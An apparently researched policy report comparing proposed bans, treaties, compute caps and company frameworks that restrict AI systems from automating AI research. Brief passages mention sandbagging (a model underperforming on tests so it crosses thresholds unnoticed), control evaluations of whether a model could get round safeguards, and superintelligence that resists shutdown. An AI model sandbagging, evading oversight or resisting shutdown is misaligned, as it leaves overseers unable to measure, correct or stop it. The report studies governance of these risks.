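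The rule applies to "found systems", ControlAI's term for AI that comes out of mathematical optimisation instead of being written by people. A language model is a found system because its developers write a training program, which then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. A calculator is not a found system, nor is a script whose every step was written by a programmer. This definition keeps the ban from covering all the ordinary software that laboratories use to build AI.

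ControlAI gave two reasons for the condition. One was to avoid an unforeseen intelligence explosion by keeping the feedback loop slow enough for people to supervise and understand. The other was to stop a determined group from using AI to break through the other limits on AI development.

The second reason helps explain why ControlAI chose to ban this work instead of licensing it. A licensing system needs a measurable threshold, and in its later proposals ControlAI based it on the computation used in training. If AI-led research made training ten times as efficient, a developer could build the same model with a tenth of the computation and might no longer need a licence. Human researchers also make training more efficient, so regulators would have to lower the threshold periodically anyway. The argument for a ban is that automated research could make the threshold outdated faster than regulators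 could revise it.

ControlAI expects that the first-phase measures, if countries carry them out correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It does not commit to ending the ban on AIs improving AIs after that. The third phase implies that people might eventually build much more powerful AI under human control, but that would depend on scientific progress, which has no fixed timetable.

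### The two rules compared

The five questions from the start of this reference bring out how far apart the two rules are.

| Question | IDAIS, Beijing | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Any AI that could copy itself, or build a system of similar or greater ability | Found systems that have a major role in improving AI |
| Which act does it restrict? | Developing or deploying a system that could do this alone | Using AI for this research and development, including inside a company |
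| What exception exists? | Explicit human approval and assistance | Minor help, such as trivial functions and typing errors |
| What would lift it? | No condition given | No expiry date, though the measures should hold for 20 years |
| Who must obey? | Nobody until governments legislate | Nobody until governments legislate |

The exceptions make the biggest practical difference. If an engineer approves a training run that AI agents have designed, the Beijing rule allows it, at least on the looser reading. *A Narrow Path* forbids it because the agents had a major role in the research, even if the engineer or the head of the company approves. ControlAI's condition is therefore close to a flat prohibition, since it exempts minor help from AI but provides no way to get approval for anything more.

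The Beijing rule is stricter in one respect. It applies to any system that can improve itself on its own, while ControlAI's condition concerns the role an AI actually plays. A company could train a model with excellent research skills and comply with ControlAI's first condition by never using it for AI research, though it might still break one of the other three.

### Too unpopular or too weak

Within days, a reader objected to the first condition in the comments on the announcement of *A Narrow Path*. The reader argued that it was not worth including in a safety plan because it added little protection and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, but was willing to keep the other three conditions.

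On protection, the critic considered two dangers that only this condition addresses. The critic called an accidental intelligence explosion a controversial possibility, and thought there were better ways to deal with malicious groups who might use AI to build dangerous models faster. On practicality, the critic doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between a major and a minor contribution. Many programmers already let an assistant write a whole function and then edited it. The assistant was much quicker than they were, but it was unclear how much time it had to save before its contribution counted as major. The critic also expected laboratories to resist this rule more than most rules, because it interfered with research, their main activity.

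ControlAI's side replied by asking whether the critic still found the condition too onerous after reading the detailed policy. They argued that because the policy covered only found systems, it would affect a very small part of all AI activity and leave most harmless software alone. The critic ended by asking whether this definition wouldn't apply to nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since optimisation produces their weights, in which case the rule would still be fairly onerous.

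Both points are correct, but the second matters more to a laboratory. The definition exempts a script written by a programmer to search for better training settings. If a language model writes the same script, a found system has contributed to AI research, and people must again argue over whether the contribution is major or minor. The assistants that programmers want to use are found systems, so the definition does not help with the hardest cases.

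The critic's argument about protection is weaker than the one about practicality. Whether an intelligence explosion would happen was disputed in October 2024 and still is, but a safety plan should cover some dangers that may never happen. It is also not obvious that other measures would handle malicious groups better if improved software keeps reducing the computation they need. The critic wanted a cheaper plan built around control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get round them. These could make automated research safer inside a laboratory that runs them, but they would not slow it down, so society would get no extra time to adapt.

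Another commenter on the same page objected that regulators can find and monitor large data centres, but this does not easily stop improvements in algorithms, which people can work on with much less hardware. The objection also applies to the ban on AIs improving AIs. If a company ran AI researchers on a small cluster with small test models, an inspector might notice little until the company used the results to train a large model. Enforcing the ban would require inspectors inside the companies, which ControlAI later proposed.

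### From a plan to a bill

ControlAI next wrote policy briefs for individual countries. The British one, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning the government's AI Security Institute into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Data centres and cloud companies would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 of these operations per second. A data centre at that limit would take more than three years to reach the training threshold, so the regulator would know about the hardware well before anyone could use it to train a model that needed a licence. The third licence would be for people who build applications on a licensed model.

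The ban applies alongside the licensing rules and has no size threshold. AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", whether or not their developer has a licence. Elsewhere in the brief, though, ControlAI describes the regulator's job as prohibiting "autonomous self-improvement", a narrower ban that would allow a good deal of AI research under human direction. An edition of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* for other countries adds penalties, allowing a regulator to revoke the licences of a developer that broke a prohibition, delete its AI systems and prosecute it.

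ControlAI had to choose between the two versions when it wrote legislation. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's strategy for lobbying legislators, reports that it has drafted bills for the UK and the US, and lists automated AI research among the precursors of superintelligence that governments should prohibit. Parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the British draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

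ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can displace or bypass the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would make it a crime to develop such a system, or to intentionally work on a "precursor accelerant", an objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research and development as a precursor accelerant.

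The definition of automated AI research is broad in some respects. It includes proposing hypotheses, choosing training methods, generating data and running whole research projects. It also includes designing and manufacturing AI chips, so it would cover the hardware loops.

But the research counts only if the AI acts with "material autonomy". This means that the AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved these before "each material stage". If a person has approved them at every stage, the work falls outside the definition, however much of it the AI does.

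The draft bill is a large change from *A Narrow Path*. An engineer who approves an AI-designed training run would break the original condition, but under the draft bill, approval before each material stage would exempt the run from the ban on automated research. ControlAI kept the word "prohibition" but made the rule conditional, which brings it much closer to the Beijing red line. The draft is more precise than the Beijing statement about timing, since one signature at the start of a year's research would not be enough. It is no more precise about who approves. Any "natural person" could approve the work, including the company's own staff, and the draft does not require them to understand it or to be independent.

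Approval would not protect a company completely, because a separate clause makes it a crime to pursue superintelligence intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. The draft presumes a substantial risk where work has materially improved an AI's ability to do any of four things independently: carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies. A laboratory whose engineers approved every stage could still face prosecution if the resulting model was much better at hacking. Following a voluntary safety code would be no defence to a charge of intentional development. This clause may restrict automated research more than the one that names it, because frontier models tend to improve at several of these skills together.

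A person who intentionally engages in automated AI research, as the draft defines it, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continued. Inspectors could enter its premises and test its models, and the Home Secretary could order it to suspend work. Inspectors could also examine its research records as well as count its chips, which addresses part of the objection about small clusters. The draft has no expiry date. Its offences cover only work that takes place substantially in the UK, but it would require the government to seek an international agreement.

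Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. He described superintelligence in Parliament as "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill's definition of superintelligence, as quoted by Out-Law, differs by one word from the definition in ControlAI's draft, so other details may also have changed.

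Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

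In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. In a press release carried by the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The phrase "instead of humans" suggests a narrower target than ControlAI's original condition, since a researcher who uses an AI assistant is still doing the research.

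## 2025: the red lines call, the superintelligence statement and draft treaties

The British and American bills of 2026 each combine a ban on superintelligence with limits on work that might lead to it. In 2025, campaigners and researchers mostly proposed these rules separately. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggested banning a process, self-improvement by an AI system without permission. FLI wanted to ban an outcome, superintelligence, by whatever method it was reached. Others proposed limits on inputs, mainly the computing power that goes into a model.

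The rival rules had some of the same supporters. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported both the red lines call and FLI's statement, and Anthony Aguirre, who wrote one of the input proposals, is FLI's executive director. But the rules would apply differently to a laboratory that uses AI to improve AI.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a meeting marking the United Nations' 80th anniversary. According to the launch press release from Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. They included nine former heads of state or ministers, ten Nobel laureates, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. By mid-2026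 the campaign listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a few paragraphs long. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The word "binding" comes from the press release, not the call. In the release, the organisers warned of escalating risks without "binding international rules". The difference is small, since robust enforcement is hard to imagine without a binding agreement.

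The call doesn't name any specific red lines. Self-replication and self-improvement appear only in the FAQ that the organisers published alongside it. One example there is a prohibition on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line, and that the FAQ may not reflect every signatory's views. Signing the call therefore did not mean agreeing to a ban on self-improvement, which may have made it easier for senior staff at AI companies to sign.

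The example, which the organisers credit to Chinese and American scientists, is a looser version of the Beijing red line. The word "significantly" exempts small improvements. The Beijing scientists required human "approval and assistance", but this version requires only authorisation, so no person would have to take part in the work. Neither version specifies who may give permission.

The example also fits awkwardly with the organisers' definition of a red line, a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", because it permits self-improvement whenever somebody authorises it. The rule forbids in all circumstances only systems that can improve themselves without authorisation.

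### Biological weapons and cloning as precedents

In the press release, the organisers cited past agreements on biological weapons and human cloning. Both show that governments can agree to renounce a technology, but neither is a good model for enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it. The UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 is not binding. Few companies or governments stood to gain much from cloning people, whereas AI companies expect to gain a great deal from automating their research.

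The organisers' longer list of precedents includes a better one, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. It created a verification body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch its destruction, but checking compliance with the example red line on self-improvement would be much harder, because they would have to establish what a model could do unsupervised.

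The signatories want red lines to be clear and verifiable. The organisers say any treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification methods that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. The self-improvement example does not yet meet these standards. It gives no measure of "significantly" and leaves open whether one authorisation covers a single training run or a year of research. As with the Beijing rule, an inspector could not tell from a log of approvals whether anyone had understood what was approved.

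The end-of-2026 deadline is also less demanding than it looks, because the organisers' suggested timetable leaves the agreement itself and its enforcement for later. By the deadline, either somebody would initiate a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

The campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Self-improvement was not listed separately, though it would presumably come under loss of control.

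### The superintelligence statement

FLI launched its statement on 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The full text appears in FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which now carries a later date. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force at least until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

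Neither the statement nor the press release mentions self-improvement or automated research. In the release, FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a somewhat lower bar than far exceeding them at essentially all cognitive tasks.

The signatories came from across American politics and beyond it, and included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

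Signatories interpreted the statement differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are defensible. The prohibition could be lifted under certain conditions, one of which is about safety, as Russell said. But it has no exceptions, so even a very careful laboratory could not win approval for its own project, and the rule would work as a ban until the conditions held for everyone.

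The wording "not lifted before" makes the conditions necessary for ending the prohibition, but not necessarily sufficient. Public support is a separate requirement from safety, so superintelligence would remain prohibited if the public did not want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. The statement does not specify who would judge whether the consensus is broad or public support is strong.

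FLI published the statement with a poll of Americans, in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is good evidence of support for the statement's first condition. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, made a stronger claim, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The release reports that only 5% supported the current lack of regulation, but some of the other 95% may want more regulation and still want American companies to develop superintelligence first, and others may have no opinion.

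For recursive self-improvement, the main weakness of an outcome ban is that it may take effect too late. A company could automate all its research and go through many rounds of accelerating improvement before anyone could show that it had built superintelligence. It could also build superintelligence by accident, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A regulator could treat earlier work as an attempt to develop superintelligence, but would then need a rule about which work counts. ControlAI's draft bill provides one by requiring the government to list automated AI research as a precursor.

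### Caps on computing power

Limits on inputs take effect earlier, because a regulator can measure computing power before a model exists. In *Keep the Future Human*, published in March, Aguirre (2025) proposed capping both the computation used to train a model and the speed at which an AI system can run. He wanted these caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, which he thought likely once AI systems became as good as people at AI research. He added that the runaway had arguably begun.

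In his worked example, the training cap is 10^27 FLOP and the running cap is 10^20 FLOP per second. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the running cap equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed. The running cap would limit how many automated researchers could work together as one system. But better software would let the same chips run more researchers, so progress could still accelerate under the cap if the returns to research were high enough.

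No developer could get permission to exceed Aguirre's caps, but countries could agree to raise them, for example if scientists learned to prove that more powerful systems were safe. Below the caps, a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would still need official approval of its safety plan before training, and a safety case before release.

He proposed starting in the United States, where the government would ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap. It would encourage other countries to do the same, and could end the American pause if they refused. It would then require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Finally, the countries that host advanced chip-making would set up an international agency to oversee training and use.

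Compliance would depend on security features in the chips, similar to those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. A chip could stop working unless a remote "governor" kept renewing its permission, and could connect only to chips on an approved list. The governor could also check a chip's location by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Aguirre argued that because only a handful of companies design and make advanced AI chips, governments could enforce the caps without watching ordinary computer users.

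Only clusters capable of at least 10^18 FLOP per second would need the governor's regular permission. A cluster running at that speed would take more than 30 years to reach the training cap, so smaller ones could do little harm on their own if the cap was set at the right level.

Aguirre dealt with AI doing AI research in a footnote and an appendix. In the footnote, he wrote that it would be wise to forbid systems "that can autonomously self-improve", along with self-replicating ones, but he did not define them. In the appendix, on how to count computation, he proposed that a model's total include every earlier computation that could have affected it. If one AI system made training data for another, the computation that trained the first would count towards the second. The count would continue back through earlier systems, stopping wherever a person had made "a significant change to the input".

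### A draft treaty with much lower limits

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty with notes on each article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states, with each able to veto its decisions. It sets a training limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

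| Limit | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of existing models forbidden above | No separate limit | 10^23 FLOP |
| Training that needs registration or approval | Registration above 10^25 FLOP | Approval above 10^22 FLOP |
| Running a model | 10^20 FLOP per second | No fixed cap, but inspectors monitor the chips |
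| Clusters under special supervision | At least 10^18 FLOP per second | More than 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second |

Developers had already passed the lower limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below this because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could allow larger training runs for safe purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

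American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would show them the code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. This part of the treaty is a conditional prohibition. The Beijing scientists left open who would have to give approval, whereas the treaty assigns that power to the inspectors and not to the company's engineers.

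The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the drafters added a presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A government could then enforce a ban on superintelligence by measuring inputs. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues presented the treaty as what the prohibition in FLI's statement "could look like in practice".

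The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. The drafters left the exact conditions for ending it to later debate, but suggested a years-long record of solving misalignment problems, an established consensus on methods for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

### Algorithms that escape the caps

Any cap on computing power faces the same objection as ControlAI's licensing threshold, that better algorithms would make it outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in a little over six years, and one that needs 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, would need only 10^22 in just over four. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty would allow people to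 own without supervision, could do that much training in about a week.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If the computation needed fell steadily, regulators could at least see their limits becoming outdated, but they might get no warning of a jump. Researchers could also find a way of building AI that needs far less computation than current methods.

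Aguirre cited a study of image recognition in which the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and accepted that a cap would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved as quickly. He proposed letting the international agency lower the cap. If computation stopped mattering much, governments would have to regulate by risk or capability.

Lowering the cap works only while dangerous training needs a large cluster. Scher and colleagues pointed out that, if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. They doubted that anyone could monitor those computers, and thought it would be wrong to try. Their draft treaty lets officials lower the thresholds, even at short notice, and also restricts the research that makes lower thresholds necessary.

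The restrictions cover training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs. They also cover ways to train a model across many scattered computers, and research into designing or making better AI chips. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but states could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

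The drafters conceded that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but cited American nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Since 1946, information about how to make atomic weapons has been restricted by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

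Their answer to the objection is sound in principle. If abilities depend on both computation and algorithms, a lasting halt has to limit both. But this replaces a measurement problem with a harder detection problem, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

### Checking compliance

Most of the treaty's verification scheme concerns chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. A cluster just small enough to avoid supervision would take about two years to train a model at the 10^24 limit, so cheating this way would be possible but impractical. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to their destination.

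At the declared facilities, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also restrict the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needed much faster connections than running one, so slow cables would let a data centre serve users but not train large models.

The coalition would monitor research by watching the people who do it. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. These measures would probably expose a large secret project, since many people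 would have to stay silent. The drafters admitted that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

If one country suspected another, it could request an inspection of a site, and the host would have to allow access within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratories. The other could treat this as a warning sign, though not proof of cheating, and would have to rely on its intelligence services and the results of routine monitoring.

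### A search for a better algorithm

Suppose a laboratory has a model it may legally use. An engineer authorises AI agents running on this model to look for a better training algorithm. The agents propose several hundred changes, test them on small models and find one that cuts the computation needed by two-thirds, about a year's progress at the usual rate. The engineer approves the change for the next model.

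The Global Call itself contains no rule that applies to the search. The organisers' example of a red line would allow the search because a person authorised it. The example would prohibit a model that could start such a search and improve itself without authorisation, but at this laboratory only the engineer can decide to start one.

FLI's statement does not cover the search either, since a better algorithm is not superintelligence. Someone could argue that a company openly aiming to build superintelligence is already developing it, and that the search is part of that work. The statement is too short to settle this.

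Aguirre's caps would also allow the search, provided that the agents used less than 10^20 FLOP per second and the test models were small. But his method of counting computation could put the laboratory's next model over the cap. Suppose the current model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the next one will take the same. If the agents designed the new algorithm, their own model's training counts towards the next model, bringing the total to at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is over the cap. If the engineer made a significant change to the algorithm, the earlier computation no longer counts, and the next model is legal.

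The computation counted for each AI-designed generation would include that of the generations before it, so a laboratory that left the design entirely to AI would soon use up its allowance. Aguirre's rule on computing power would therefore partly serve as a rule against full autonomy. However, his examples concern training data, and he did not discuss algorithms discovered by AI. Regulators would also have to decide which human changes were significant, a problem much like the dispute over major and minor help in *A Narrow Path*.

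Only the draft treaty would restrict the search itself. Developing a method that cuts the computation for general-purpose training by two-thirds would probably count as restricted research, whether an engineer or an AI system did it. Officials could in theory classify the work as controlled and let it continue, but the drafters wrote in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Inspectors would also refuse any training run above 10^22 FLOP that used the new method, because it would not be on the list of approved techniques.

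The treaty's monitoring might still miss the search. The agents' work is mostly running an existing model, which the treaty allows, and the test models could be small enough to need no approval. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They wanted the treaty in force before any model could automate much of AI development. Once such a model existed, they wrote, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive checks.

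In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgement is harder to rely on now that companies use their models to run experiments as well as write code.

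## 2023 to 2026: the controls companies adopted for automated AI research

Principle 22 called for strict controls but did not specify them. The companies doing automated AI research wrote most of the controls for it themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company chooses capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and sets out the safeguards it intends to have once a model reaches one.

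The early versions of these policies included promises to stop. In its trial version, OpenAI would develop a model further only if it rated the risk left after safeguards as "high" or lower, on a scale that ended at "critical". An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

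### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a joint version of this promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how it planned to stay below them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

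This conditional prohibition covers development as well as release, but each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges the results. The commitments did not require a threshold for automated AI research, so a company that never set one promised nothing specific about it. They also gave no one outside the company a veto. Four months later, the Venice scientists suggested giving one to independent experts. The commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them.

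### What counts as automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold several times. An earlier version of its policy set the threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or to speed up AI progress dramatically. The company split these into two levels with separate safeguards in March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified the definition in April. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the current test, which a company can meet through the abilities of one model or through the pace of progress across models.

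Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also has two.

| Threshold | What meets it | Main safeguards | Does development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI that doubles the pace of progress | Close monitoring, stronger security, alignment tests and risk reports | Only if Anthropic chooses |
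| OpenAI, High | AI as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development as well as release | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use that has made progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 | Security controls and a safety case | Possibly, case by case |
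| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety case | Possibly, case by case |

A laboratory could cross any of these thresholds while its managers still approved every training run, so the thresholds could apply in cases that the Beijing red line allows.

### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It compares its pace with the fastest sustained progress it has observed without significant help from AI, and with the progress it would now expect without that help. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The progress Anthropic would now expect without AI is the hardest part to check, because nobody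 can observe it.

Zinner also notes Anthropic's statement that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the growth formula from the start of this report, the effort needed to double the pace of progress depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, research effort would have to quadruple, but if it is 1.40, the average that Chan and colleagues used, effort would have to rise by only about 64%. A company could therefore know exactly how much AI helped its researchers and still be unsure whether it had reached the threshold.

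OpenAI's Critical level has similar problems. Its example of a generational improvement is going from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in four weeks. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or say how many months of this pace count as "several". It also objects that the test comes too late, because at five times the 2024 pace, seven months of waiting would allow nearly three years' worth of progress before anyone had to act.

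The objection about delay applies only to the test of speed. OpenAI could also declare that it had reached the Critical level as soon as it had a superhuman research-scientist agent, without waiting for months of faster progress. But the framework doesn't explain how to recognise such an agent, so in a disputed case the company might well rely on the slower test.

The same critique proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be much more definite, but it would require a set of two-month tasks, which are expensive to build and to try out on people, and success at them would not show how much faster research was going. The independent judge is the better part of the proposal. According to the critique, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, in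 every tracked category in its system card except self-improvement.

Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a threshold. In its 2025 reports on its Gemini models, it measured research ability with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks on which human experts have also been timed. These tests measure engineering skill, whereas Google's acceleration threshold depends on how much AI has already changed the pace of progress. A model could score well before it has changed that pace, so the tests are useful as a warning.

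### What a company has to do at the threshold

When a model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber abilities, the company requires safeguards against misalignment before using it on a large scale internally. For High self-improvement abilities, OpenAI specifically requires only security controls, which make a model harder to steal. A separate provision calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with High abilities can also carry out long tasks without direction. It is odd that the cyber requirements cover internal use more explicitly, since a self-improvement loop starts with a company's own use of a model.

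OpenAI has no separate threshold for self-replication, the other half of Principle 22. The company lists it as a subject for research, along with "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on tests. A model that did this could cross any of the thresholds without the company noticing.

The Critical level is the closest any of the three policies comes to a ban. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A committee of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so.

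OpenAI has reached a Critical level once, in cybersecurity, where the same halting rule applies. In August 2026 it said that its unreleased model Astra might qualify. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also described the stronger safeguards it had prepared, and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI therefore judged that it had met the rule's conditions within weeks. A Critical finding for self-improvement could lead to an equally short halt, though safeguards for fully automated research might take longer to devise than safeguards against hacking.

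Google DeepMind conducts a review when a model reaches a capability threshold. Since September 2025, it has required a safety case before releasing a model with advanced research abilities or using one on a large scale internally. If the available safeguards seem inadequate, its response may include pausing deployment or development, but it has not committed to a pause in advance.

Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state at its threshold, in which it would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment by examining their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Risk reports, subject to external review, would describe the findings. These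 measures are much closer to the controls Principle 22 required than anything in the principle itself. But Anthropic calls them plans, and it no longer makes further development depend on carrying them out.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, which concerned entry-level researchers. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

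Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards moved into the second group. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

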